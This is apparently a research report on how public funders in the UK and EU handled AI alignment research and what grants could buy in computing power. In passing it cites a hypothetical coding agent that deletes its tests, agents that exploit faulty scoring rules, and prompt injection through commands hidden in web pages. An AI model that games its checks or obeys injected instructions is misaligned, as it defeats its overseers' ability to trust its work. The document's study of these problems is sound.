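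The £33 million came from the Strategic Priorities Fund, which UKRI intended for research that combined disciplines, research that crossed the boundaries between councils and government departments, and strategically important work that no other scheme could support. Alignment would have suited the last purpose well. But EPSRC won the money with an idea from its ideas bank, and someone would first have had to add alignment to that bank.

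### One hub and six nodes

UKRI divided the programme between a coordinating hub and several research teams called nodes. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) lists the hub's grant as £11.7 million and each node's as £3 million. The grants covered 80% of the research costs and the universities paid the rest, so the hub's grant supported about £14.6 million of work.

The hub brought together the University of Southampton, which led it, King's College London and the University of Nottingham. It had more than 60 partners at the start, including BAE Systems, Boeing, the BBC, Microsoft Research and Unilever. The nodes call had seven topics, with one node for each. UKRI announced winners for six:

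- Trust, led by Heriot-Watt University
- Verifiability (checking that a system meets its requirements), led by the University of Leicester
- Security, led by Lancaster University
- Resilience, led by the University of York
- Functionality, led by the University of Bristol
- Governance and regulation, led by the University of Edinburgh

The missing topic was responsibility, meaning who should answer for what an autonomous system does. UKRI tried again in February 2021, when EPSRC's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Programme* (2021) offered up to £3 million for the same subject, this time as up to four smaller grants. One unsuccessful competition was therefore not enough to remove a topic from the official list, which never included alignment.

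Academics from any discipline could apply. According to the University of Cambridge's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019), a notice for its own researchers, a node's leader had to live in the UK and hold a post at lecturer level or above in a university or an eligible research institute. That ruled out most postdoctoral researchers and anyone working independently, groups that included much of the small alignment field.

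The programme moved quickly by the standards of public funding. Research Professional News reported the announcement on 28 October 2019. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a notice from the British drone industry's association, ARPAS-UK, gave a deadline of 12 December for outline proposals to run the hub. UKRI sent the best of these to outside reviewers, interviewed the applicants and named the winner in June 2020, less than eight months after the announcement. Outlines for the nodes were due in February 2020, and the nodes started work that November, a little over a year after the announcement. IARPA took about as long with TrojAI, but that year or so leaves out the time EPSRC spent developing the idea and bidding for the money.

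### Would an alignment project have qualified?

UKRI defined autonomous systems broadly, as anything from software algorithms to robots that can make independent decisions, learn and change their behaviour. It wanted them to "function as expected for their purpose". A project on the coding agent that deletes its tests would clearly have met that description. In the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Anna Angus-Smyth, EPSRC's head of AI and robotics, also said the programme aimed to make systems that "operate in line with human values".

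But the money was meant to get people to accept autonomous systems. UKRI spoke of "tearing down barriers" that stop society from trusting and using them, and Angus-Smyth spoke of reducing barriers to adoption. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a page from Horizon, a research institute at Nottingham, starts with the damage public opinion can do to an industry, citing genetically modified crops and fracking. Andrew Grotto of the US National Security Council had made the same comparison with genetically modified crops at the White House workshop in 2016.

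This rationale leaves room for alignment research, since nobody would adopt a machine known to pursue the wrong goals, but it favours problems that worry today's customers. In slides for a defence workshop, Middleton (2021), who helped to lead the hub's defence work, listed each industry's main concerns: safe vehicles, ethical remote care, fair loans, and data privacy in the home. A bank worries about whether its software treats borrowers fairly and has little reason to ask what a much more capable system might do.

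An alignment team would also have been unlikely to win the nodes competition. It would have had to propose £3 million of research across several disciplines and beat every other proposal for the only node on its topic, such as verifiability. Funding from the hub would have been easier to get. The hub reserved up to £5 million at full cost for small projects of £50,000 to £150,000 each, open to any UK research organisation, and planned to hold two calls a year. Some of the grants were for early-career researchers who wanted to test an idea. A project to detect game-playing agents that exploit a faulty scoring rule would have fitted both the budget and the purpose.

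### What the programme produced

The programme presented its results in London over two days in March 2024. The brochure, UKRI TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), lists the talks and 26 exhibits. On a generous reading, four exhibits bear on alignment. One was a framework for verifying complex autonomous systems, and another let people describe scenarios for simulated tests of driving software. The other two, on healthcare and transport, dealt with whether the people accountable for an autonomous system know enough about it to control it.

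The other exhibits included robotic wheelchairs, early detection of forest pests, grippers that can pick up paper cranes, a robot that teaches autistic children about cause and effect, and a jazz quartet with three AI players. Several were about who is responsible when things go wrong. No title among the talks or exhibits mentions alignment, mistaken goals or AI more capable than today's.

Titles are weak evidence of what the research covered, because the organisers of a public event will naturally prefer projects with popular appeal, such as a jazz quartet, to mathematical work. Some of the technical work may have been more relevant than its titles suggest. But the work on verification and testing has the same limit as DARPA's Assured Autonomy, since a system can meet its written requirements and still do the wrong thing. The work on human control is closer to alignment research, because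 a supervisor who understands the coding agent might notice the deleted tests. A method designed for hospital software seems less likely to help when the system is better than its supervisors at the task.

The closest matches are the verifiability node, which received about £3 million, or a tenth of the programme's funding, and a few smaller projects. Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals of alignment: task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance. Most of the technical nodes would count as work on task reliability, and the work on governance and responsibility belongs under social judiciousness. Funding for takeover avoidance appears to have been zero or close to it.

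### The Turing Institute and the doctoral centres

EPSRC also helped set up the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, headed its Safe and Ethical AI programme. CHIA's *Adrian Weller*, a Cambridge profile, lists interests that largely match the parts of trustworthy AI: explainability, fairness, robustness, privacy and safety. In 2019 the institute worked with the government on AI ethics and safety guidance for public bodies. The guidance set out the harms AI systems can cause and ways to prevent them.

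At a Turing event in March 2021, a session on priorities for safe and ethical AI started from a passage by the AI Council, the government's panel of expert advisers. In the passage, reported in AIhub's *AI UK* (2021), the council argues that Britain will get the full benefits of AI only if everyone has "full confidence in the science and the technologies", and calls for accountability, ethics and transparency. The autonomous systems programme rested on the same case for safety. But Weller was also a programme director at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studied long-term risks from AI, so the publicly funded institute had someone in charge of safety who knew the argument for alignment research well.

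Doctoral training received more money than autonomous systems. The government spent up to £100 million on 16 centres for doctoral training in AI, which covered 1,000 PhDs over five years. One centre, run by King's College London and Imperial College London, specialised in safe and trusted AI. An equal share would have given it about £6 million and 60 students. Doctoral students have some freedom to choose their topics, so a few could well have worked on alignment with public money without any funder deciding that they should. When ministers described the centres in 2022, they mentioned healthcare, climate change and commercial opportunities.

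### Who paid for research on AI risk

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge studies threats to human survival, including advanced AI. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded it in 2012 before they had any long-term funding.

In January 2013 they and colleagues from Oxford applied to the European Research Council for a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". CSER reported that reviewers ranked it highly but rejected it in the final round. The applicants had thought this bid unlikely to succeed, because they were asking for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline. An application to the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council later that year was also ranked highly but rejected. The high rankings show that public reviewers could take the subject seriously,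 and the rejections do not prove hostility, since most good proposals fail.

Charities then funded work that the research councils had not. A grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* programme started in October 2015. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) reports that the centre grew from one researcher to eight within a year. One of the eight worked on decision theory for advanced AI, while others studied biological risks and forecasting methods.

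In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave Cambridge £10 million for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College and Berkeley. The trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking" (University of Cambridge, 2015). The proposal came out of CSER. Its main author, Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015) that the centre would have the safe long-term development of AI "at its core", along with nearer problems such as autonomous weapons. The grant was to fund about ten postdoctoral researchers over ten years. He thought its length especially important because it would let talented people expect a lasting career in the subject.

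At Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute had a European grant through its director, Nick Bostrom, but its largest donor was Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that also funded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy's 2018 pledge was the largest gift in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* gives a slightly higher maximum for the pledge, and Good Ventures, its partner foundation, lists an earlier grant for general support.

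| Centre | Charitable funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Leverhulme Trust | £10 million | Ten years, announced 2015 |
| CSER | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $2.7 million (about £1.8 million) | 2015 to 2018 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | Before the 2018 award |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.4 million | Three years from 2018 |

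These four grants total about £27 million, compared with £33 million for trustworthy autonomous systems. Smaller gifts followed. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CSER more than $200,000 by June 2022.

Not all of the £27 million was for alignment either. The figure for the largest grant was a maximum, part of that grant paid for work on pandemics and other dangers, and some of the Leverhulme money went to Berkeley. Much of the research was in philosophy, forecasting and policy. Good Ventures described the Oxford institute's main work as "strategic analysis" of existential risks. Only a small share of the charitable money would have suited someone who wanted to train models and test whether they pursued the right goals, though probably a larger share than of UKRI's money.

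### The government takes the risk seriously

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, said the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with its unpredictable effects on Britain and other countries. It added that concern about such systems was not confined to the fringes of the field. This was a change of tone from 2016, when the White House committee concluded that long-term fears should have little effect on policy.

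The practical commitments were much weaker. The government's "first focus" was the economic and social effects of existing systems. Two of the ten actions on governance dealt with long-term risk. One was to coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety, including a review of the government's technical expertise and "the value of research infrastructure". The other was to work with defence and security officials and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophes. Neither came with a budget or a call for research.

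The only link to research money was a remark that the new National AI Research and Innovation Programme, which UKRI was to run, would support safety through its "emphasis on AI theory". The theoretical work was to cover low-power AI, difficult datasets, reasoning and mathematical foundations. Better theory may well help predict what AI systems will do, but most of this work would make AI more capable whether or not it made it safer. The programme was also to include "specific routes" for high-risk ideas, which might have suited alignment research if anyone had used them for it.

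Ten months later the government published a progress report, the action plan for the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2022). It lists dozens of steps across many departments, including £117 million for the doctoral centres, £8.5 million for research on AI ethics and regulation, and a review of the country's computing needs. It does not mention long-term safety, general AI, alignment, or either of the two actions on catastrophic risk. Officials may have done unpublished work, particularly on national security, but there is no sign of research money for alignment before the government set up its AI taskforce in 2023.

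Funding AI safety research would have added little to the government's spending on AI. The government said it had put more than £2.3 billion into AI since 2014. A safety programme as large as the one on autonomous systems would have added 1.4% to that total, and a single £3 million node would have added about 0.1%.

### No case, or no route?

The people who planned the autonomous systems programme probably saw no case for a British alignment programme. They justified their research by the need for public trust, chose topics that mattered to existing industries and said almost nothing about more capable systems. But this is a poor explanation for the government's lack of an alignment programme in 2021, because ministers had just made the case for one themselves.

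The other explanation is that the funders' procedures gave alignment research no route to funding. This is largely true of national programmes. Proposals to Big Ideas needed a community, industrial interest and public enthusiasm, and a young subject concerned with future machines had little of each. Unlike a DARPA manager, who could back an unpopular idea alone, an EPSRC official needed evidence that many other people wanted it.

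Researchers could have met the requirement, however. By 2016 the Leverhulme centre had linked philosophers and computer scientists at three British universities, including Zoubin Ghahramani, a prominent machine learning researcher at Cambridge. DeepMind, in London, was an obvious industrial partner with its own safety researchers. Together they could have made a respectable submission, but there is no public sign that they did. An idea could also have an effect without winning £33 million. EPSRC based a 2022 funding call on a submission about showing uncertainty in data visually, though it had never developed that submission far enough to enter its bank of ideas.

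Smaller funding routes were open throughout. A lecturer could have sent EPSRC an alignment proposal at any time through its standard scheme, or asked the hub for £100,000. Public money could also go to a narrow topic if a department wanted work on it. In May 2022 a £3 million competition, listed by the University of Cambridge, brought researchers together for five days to devise projects on trustworthy robots for defence and national security. No department backed alignment in the same way, even after the 2021 strategy gave the Office for AI the job of coordinating work on long-term risk, because the Office was a policy team rather than a research funder.

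The procedures explain why no alignment programme developed on its own, but they would hardly have stopped a minister who wanted one. Even if UKRI had started on the day the strategy came out and moved as fast as it did with autonomous systems, the research would not have begun until about October 2022. But the call would have closed by July, in time for ministers to include it in their progress report.

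## How the European Research Council and EU programmes handled AI risk

In 2015 the European Research Council (ERC) gave Nick Bostrom, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, €2 million to study decisions about possible catastrophes, including ones caused by machine intelligence. This grant is the clearest exception to the pattern described so far. The EU programmes whose topics the European Commission sets gave much more than €2 million to trustworthy AI, but little, if any, to alignment.

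### Bostrom's grant

The project, called UnPrEDICT, aimed to improve on the precautionary principle, which roughly means holding back a risky technology until scientists understand its dangers. In the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015), Bostrom objected that investigating a danger can itself be dangerous, as with geoengineering experiments (deliberately altering the climate). He also objected that many decisions depend more on moral questions, such as what people owe to future generations, than on missing science.

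The project's objective, as CORDIS records it, had three parts:

1. Moral uncertainty: use voting theory to reach decisions when people are unsure which moral view is right.
2. Empirical uncertainty: allow for gaps in the evidence, such as "anthropic shadow". A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it, so the past may look safer than it was.
3. Case studies: work out practical principles for geoengineering, biotechnology that could be misused, and "automation and machine intelligence".

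AI was one of three cases in UnPrEDICT, a project about how to make decisions rather than how to build machines. The ERC had rejected the Cambridge and Oxford bid for "A New Science of Existential Risk" after its 2013 competition. Presenting UnPrEDICT as decision theory and moral philosophy, both established disciplines, may have helped it win funding.

By the final reporting period, which ended in March 2021, the team had replaced geoengineering with information hazards (knowledge that is dangerous to spread). CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* also describes a long report on AI by Eric Drexler and a workshop on the value alignment of advanced AI.

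The CORDIS entry for *Uncertainty and Precaution* lists 14 publications, four of which name AI in their titles. One of the four, by Drexler, presents general intelligence as a collection of AI services. The others cover openness in AI development, policy on superintelligence, and a "windfall clause" for sharing the benefits of AI. Most of the remaining publications are about biotechnology, human extinction or ethics. The paper closest to technical alignment may be *Cheating Death in Damascus*, on decision theory, by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares of MIRI. MIRI thought that the designers of advanced AI would need a better theory of rational choice. None of the 14 appears to report an experiment on an AI system.

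Public money funded research on AI takeover before 2023, but that research was in philosophy and policy. If each publication cost the same, the four on AI accounted for about €570,000 of the grant.

A search of EU grant titles for AI risk would also have missed this project, the best example of such a grant. Oxford gave its subtitle as "Ethical Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats", while CORDIS has "Environmental Decisions". The two descriptions of the research are otherwise almost identical, and "environmental" hardly fits what the team published.

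### How the ERC chooses

An ERC grant of this kind goes to one lead investigator. Under the European Research Council's *Guide for Peer Reviewers* (2019), applicants choose one of 25 panels, which between them cover all of science and scholarship. Each panel has a chair and 11 to 17 members, and works in two steps:

1. The members, acting as generalists, judge a synopsis of the project and the investigator's record. The University of Vienna's *ERC* explains that the proposals they keep may ask for up to three times the panel's budget in total.
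2. The panel considers the full proposals, ideally with written reviews from two to five outside specialists, and ranks them.

The ERC funded about 10% of applications in its early years. If a panel receives 100 proposals of equal cost and can afford ten, it can keep at most 30 for the second step, so at least 70 would fail, usually before any outside specialist had read them. An alignment proposal that survived would get a better-informed reading than at NSF, where few computing proposals went to outside reviewers. But the first step favours people with strong records, such as Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, over newcomers with a few workshop papers. Veugelers and colleagues also found that even at the ERC, applicants with highly novel publications were less likely to win.

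The ERC's way of dividing its budget makes it easier to fund new subjects. Each panel gets money in proportion to what its applicants request. If the ERC can fund a tenth of the total requested, ten alignment proposals of €2 million each would add about €2 million to their panel's budget, enough for one grant. The panel could still give that money to other applicants, but funding an alignment proposal would not require cutting an older subject.

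Grants like these do not build a field, because when one ends, the next proposal on the subject competes with everything else on its panel. A student deciding whether to enter alignment in 2016 could not have counted on another grant. The Leverhulme Trust's ten-year grant to Cambridge, by contrast, let people expect a career.

A funder that simply followed researchers' interests could be expected to make roughly one or two alignment grants between 2014 and 2020. The ERC funded 6,707 projects worth €13.3 billion in that period, according to the Czech University of Life Sciences Prague, and about one in 20, or some 335, was on AI. At the leading machine learning conferences, 0.7% of papers from 2019 to 2022 were about safety in the narrow sense. Applying that share to the 335 projects gives about two. The comparison is rough because the two periods differ and Bostrom's work may not count as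 AI research at all.

### Safe learning and "value-aware" AI

Other EU projects came closer to technical alignment without quite reaching it. RADDICS, an ERC project that ran from January 2019 to December 2023 according to Cyberwatching.eu, studied safe exploration for machines that learn by trial and error. Safe exploration is one of the five topics in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to CORDIS, the researchers combined models that estimate the confidence of their own predictions with control theory and formal verification. Roughly, the machine tries only actions that there is good reason to think are safe.

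CORDIS describes DEUCE, another project on learning by trial and error, as seeking mathematical guarantees of safety that hold even when the machine's knowledge of its surroundings is imprecise. Both projects are useful for keeping a robot from driving off a ledge, but, like DARPA's Assured Autonomy, they help only once somebody has specified what counts as unsafe.

VALAWAI comes closest in name. It works on "value-aware" AI, including social robots that might manipulate people and medical decisions that should reflect patients' and doctors' values. The European Innovation Council funded it, a third EU route besides the ERC and the networks described below. According to CORDIS, its wider purpose is to make European AI more competitive by making it more trustworthy. This is mostly what Jha and colleagues call social judiciousness, and it has little to do with AI takeover.

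### The subsection nobody could agree on

The Commission's idea of trustworthy AI owed much to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of 52 experts it appointed in 2018. In December of that year the group published draft ethics guidelines with a subsection on longer-term concerns, including artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. The group warned in a footnote that such a system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived the self-improvement.

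Like the 2016 US plan, the European draft raised the problem of long-term AI risks. It proposed to "invest resources" in reducing uncertainty about them, even though it said their probability might be "very low". But the experts could not agree on the subsection about these risks. They labelled it "highly controversial" and asked the public for views.

Like the US plan, the draft treated loss of alignment as a problem for the distant future. The reason it gave was that engineers still had to "precisely specify" the targets of existing systems. But an engineer can specify a target precisely and still choose the wrong one.

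The group received more than 500 comments before it presented its final text in April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). In a critique posted that month, Haggstrom (2019) complained that the substance on long-term risks had been "destroyed". Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he also dismissed the phrase "trustworthy AI" as nonsense, arguing that only people can be trustworthy.

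In *Applied ethics* (2025), Metzinger blamed "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" for dismissing another of the draft's long-term concerns, artificial consciousness. His remark is not about alignment, and he was on the losing side. Still, the draft clearly shows that the experts were divided, and a divided group was unlikely to persuade the Commission to fund research on the subject.

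The final guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; environmental and societal well-being; and accountability. Alignment research could fit under the first two, but an official who turned the headings into funding topics would not have seen the word "alignment" in them.

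### Fifty million euros for networks

In July 2019 the Commission opened a €50 million call for networks of AI research centres, with a November deadline (BayFOR, *AI Excellence in Europe*, 2019). Up to four networks could expect about €12 million each, and a project to coordinate them €2 million.

CORDIS's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, the official description of the call, calls "ethical and trustworthy" AI the trademark of AI made in Europe. It cites the Commission's 2018 plans but not the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines, so the experts may have had little influence on this call, though they did influence some of the winners. In the handbook of trustworthy AI from TAILOR, one of the four networks, the entry *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* credits the guidelines with having "set the stage"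 for the subject.

Safety was an eligible topic, alongside explanation, bias, reliability and verification, so a network could have included a team on reward hacking. But the Commission wanted challenges "with industrial relevance", progress that researchers could demonstrate on practical uses, and companies to help set the priorities. As in Britain's autonomous systems programme, this favoured problems that existing customers had noticed.

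An organised lobby also helped. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, published its plan for AI research in June 2018. In a statement from DFKI, the German AI research centre, CLAIRE claimed that a Commission white paper of February 2020 had adopted all the key parts of that plan, and called its own results in the networks call a "resounding success". CLAIRE had reason to exaggerate its influence, but alignment researchers had no comparable European body to write a plan for them.

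### ELSA

The guidelines' influence is much clearer in the next round. In 2021 the Commission asked for a network on "safe and secure AI". CORDIS's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres* lists three topics: technical robustness and safety, privacy-preserving techniques and infrastructures, and human agency and oversight. The first and third match headings in the guidelines, and the second is close to another.

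The winner was ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI. The University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project* lists a budget of €7.43 million from September 2022 to August 2026. ELSA has 26 research institutions and companies, according to Lancaster University. An equal split would give each about €286,000, or roughly €71,000 a year, which might pay for one researcher.

The Commission had left room for other topics by adding that proposals were "not limited to" the three. It also expected the work to reach technology readiness levels 4 to 5, which require showing that a technology works in a laboratory or a realistic setting. As at DARPA and NSF, a project on faulty scoring rules could have met that standard more easily than one on self-modifying machines.

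*Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023) set out the plans of ELSA's researchers nine months after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers start from threat models, which specify what an attacker can do, and look for proofs that a system will withstand any attack of that kind. Their test cases include self-driving cars, health, robotics and cybersecurity.

The agenda has a chapter on large language models, mostly about security and privacy. The main problem it describes is that these models cannot reliably tell instructions from data. If a model reads a web page containing a command hidden by an attacker, it may follow that command instead of the user's. The researchers had demonstrated such attacks themselves, and they also cited theoretical work on the limits of alignment training. But they spent only one sentence on the wider debate about general AI and alignment. They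 agreed that it deserved attention, then turned to "the imminent risks of the current technology".

That was a reasonable choice for a network led by a cybersecurity institute, since the attacks already affected products. But threat models, like DARPA's GARD programme, do not cover a system that pursues the wrong goal with no attacker involved. ELSA's research on human oversight was more relevant to alignment.

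ELSA's interests later widened. A presentation by ELSA (2026) mentions models with "systemic risk" (the EU's term for the most powerful general-purpose models) and a joint study with the non-profit SaferAI on how AI affects cybersecurity risks.

### Which route was more open

The ERC was more open to alignment research than the European Commission's calls for proposals were. Bostrom won an ERC grant to study catastrophe from machine intelligence a year before the White House named value alignment as a priority. A computer scientist working on reward hacking could have applied to the ERC in any year, because no official had to choose the subject first. To get money from the Commission's calls, the same person would have had to wait for a suitable topic, join a group of institutions from several countries and connect the work to a practical use.

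The Commission could have done more for the field. The two rounds of networks were worth about €57 million, nearly 30 times Bostrom's grant. One line on value alignment in the 2019 call might have led a network to spend a tenth of its €12 million on the subject, which would have paid for several researchers and brought them together. The final wording of the calls did not forbid applicants from including alignment under safety, but the winning applicants had little reason to do so because neither the Commission nor their industrial partners had asked for it.

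## What public grants could buy in computing power

Developers train AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and the largest models need more of them than any university can afford. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. Public funders therefore had a good excuse for not funding alignment research that involved building the largest models, but most alignment research before 2020 did not need such models.

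### An $800,000 grant

Suppose NSF gives a computer scientist $800,000 over three years to study alignment with two doctoral students. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Student Compensation* (2023) puts the full cost of a doctoral student in computer science at $65,879 a year. The university also takes overhead, a percentage of most direct costs that helps to pay for buildings and administration. The rate for research on campus is 54% at UNC Charlotte, in the same state system, according to UNC Charlotte's *Facilities and Administrative (Indirect/Overhead Costs)*. Applying that rate to everything except tuition and fees gives this budget:

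| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Two doctoral students | $395,300 |
| Overhead on the students | $173,200 |
| Rented GPUs | $150,300 |
| Overhead on the rented GPUs | $81,200 |
| Total | $800,000 |

Renting an H100, a GPU that AI companies have used widely since 2023, cost about $2.80 an hour in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The team could therefore afford

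150,300 ÷ 2.80 ≈ 53,700 GPU-hours,

or two H100s running day and night for three years. At the late 2023 price of $6.62, it would have had only 22,700 hours.

The team would do better to buy hardware. UNC Charlotte (2024) charges no overhead on equipment that costs more than $5,000, so the team could spend all of the $231,500 left after paying for the students. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, put the price of a machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, at less than $200,000. Reserving the same machine from Amazon for five years would cost about $650,000. If the team's machine ran constantly, it would provide 210,000 GPU-hours in three years. The H100 was roughly twice as fast in Khandelwal's tests, so those hours are equal to about 100,000 H100-hours, nearly double what the team could rent.

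This budget leaves more for computing than a real one would, because it omits the professor's salary, travel and pay rises. NSF's average research grant in 2021 was about $594,000, which would leave only $25,000 after paying for the same two students. A professor who wanted more GPUs could free $284,000 by hiring one student instead of two, but would then have half as many people to run the experiments.

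### The price of a frontier model

The table compares the $150,300 for rented GPUs with the estimated cost of training three frontier models, meaning models among the most capable of their time.

| Model | Year | Estimated training cost | Share the grant would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4.6 million | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $40 million | 0.4% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | $490 million | 0.03% |

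The first estimate comes from Lambda, a GPU rental company, as reported by Fortune (2024). The second, by Cottier and colleagues, covers electricity and the hardware's loss of value during training. Figures based on rental prices are about twice as high on average, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million. The third is from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, about 4,600 times what the grant could rent.

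Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in mid-2026, but companies rarely publish their costs, and newer models have probably cost more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a similar run in mid-2026 would cost about $1.7 billion.

Even these figures leave out most of the computing that companies do. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final training of models it released. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the grant's $150,300 would cover about two minutes of Anthropic's spending.

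In 2020, public programmes larger than a single grant could have paid for a frontier model. DARPA's average programme had a budget of about $12 million a year, and less than five months of that would have covered GPT-3's training. The $20 million budget of an NSF institute could have paid to train GPT-3 four times, but by 2023 the same sum would have covered only half the cost of training GPT-4.

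Public money helped build a model of GPT-3's size. GENCI, a French public body that provides computing for research, supported BigScience, the international collaboration that released BLOOM in 2022. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), one billion more than GPT-3. GPT-3 was two years old by then, but the project shows that a public funder could support research at this scale if it wanted to.

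### What universities had

Academics had lost ground to companies. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined 650 notable AI models and picked out the quarter that used the most computing power for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and academic institutions alone made one.

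The gap was much smaller in everyday research. Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at the hardware described in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Teams with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did. About 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, so most industry teams used machines that some university also had.

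Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024 what computing power they could use for a single project. A typical researcher could get four GPUs for days at a time, and the better-off could get four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Eighty-five percent had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing at three out of five or lower, and some complained of waiting two or three days for a turn. The survey was small, and the researchers recruited people partly through Twitter and word of mouth, so it may have attracted people with complaints. It also came too late to show what alignment researchers had in 2019.

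### Research that needs few GPUs, and research that needs many

Some alignment research needs no GPUs. Developing the 2016 US plan's value frameworks for self-modifying machines is a mathematical problem. The ERC funded work on decision theory through Bostrom's grant, and the main expense of such work is salaries.

Experiments on small models need almost as little computing power. For the project to detect game-playing agents that exploit a faulty scoring rule, the computer scientist might train 200 agents. If each one occupies a GPU for a day, four GPUs can finish the job in 50 days, using 4,800 GPU-hours, or about 2% of what the eight-GPU machine could provide over the whole grant. One day per agent is only an illustrative figure, but even if each agent took ten days, the experiment would use less than a quarter of the machine's time.

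Studying a large model that somebody else has trained costs more, though access is often a bigger obstacle than computing power. A researcher who wants to see how a model represents its goals needs its weights, the values of its parameters after training. Google released the weights of its language model BERT in 2018, and by 2021 about 3% of NeurIPS papers, or 65, studied BERT or its close relatives, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3's outputs but kept its weights private, so outside researchers could not examine the model's internals however many GPUs they had.

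Training a large model from scratch is the hardest of all for academics. Alignment researchers may want to do it so they can change the training and see whether the model's aims change too. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated the training time for Pythia, a family of language models built for research, by extrapolating from a few timed training steps. With efficient software, the billion-parameter version would take nine days on eight A100s, and the 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 77 days. The team with the $800,000 grant could therefore train the larger one about 14 times in three years, if it did nothing else. That would allow a controlled comparison of several training methods at that size, but not at the size of GPT-3.

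### Why computing does not explain the years before 2020

Until GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment research was mostly theory and experiments on small models, so limited computing power is a poor explanation for the lack of public funding.

Robustness research is stronger evidence. Academics who studied robustness trained image classifiers on the same university machines and competed with the same companies, yet NSF's computing directorate gave them an estimated $21 million in 2021. If poor hardware had made academic AI research not worth funding, robustness grants should have been at least as hard to get as alignment grants, since much alignment research needed no experiments.

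People were already worried about unequal access to computing, but the best-known academic groups working on AI risk were probably better supplied than most of the academics who did win grants in AI. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology companies and universities ranked in the world's top 50 had increased their share of AI research since 2012. It attributes the gap between large companies and less prestigious universities to computing power. The AI risk groups were at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge, which were all in the top 50.

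Limited computing power better explains the slow funding after 2020. Some of the most interesting questions were now about large language models, and an academic with an ordinary grant could neither train a model like GPT-3 nor examine its internals. This may have led some researchers to join companies rather than apply for grants. It would also have given review panels a fair reason to doubt proposals that depended on such a model, but not proposals on small agents. Public supercomputers already existed for projects that needed more power. In 2020 an academic team used machines at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory, to train a large protein model called ProtT5-XXL, though this took less than 1% of the computing used to train the largest industry model.

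### Public computers for AI research

Governments have since made it easier for academics to get computing time without paying for it from a grant. In the United States, NSF launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. It gives researchers time on computers owned by government agencies, universities and companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF committed $35 million over five years to a centre in San Diego that will turn the pilot into a permanent service.

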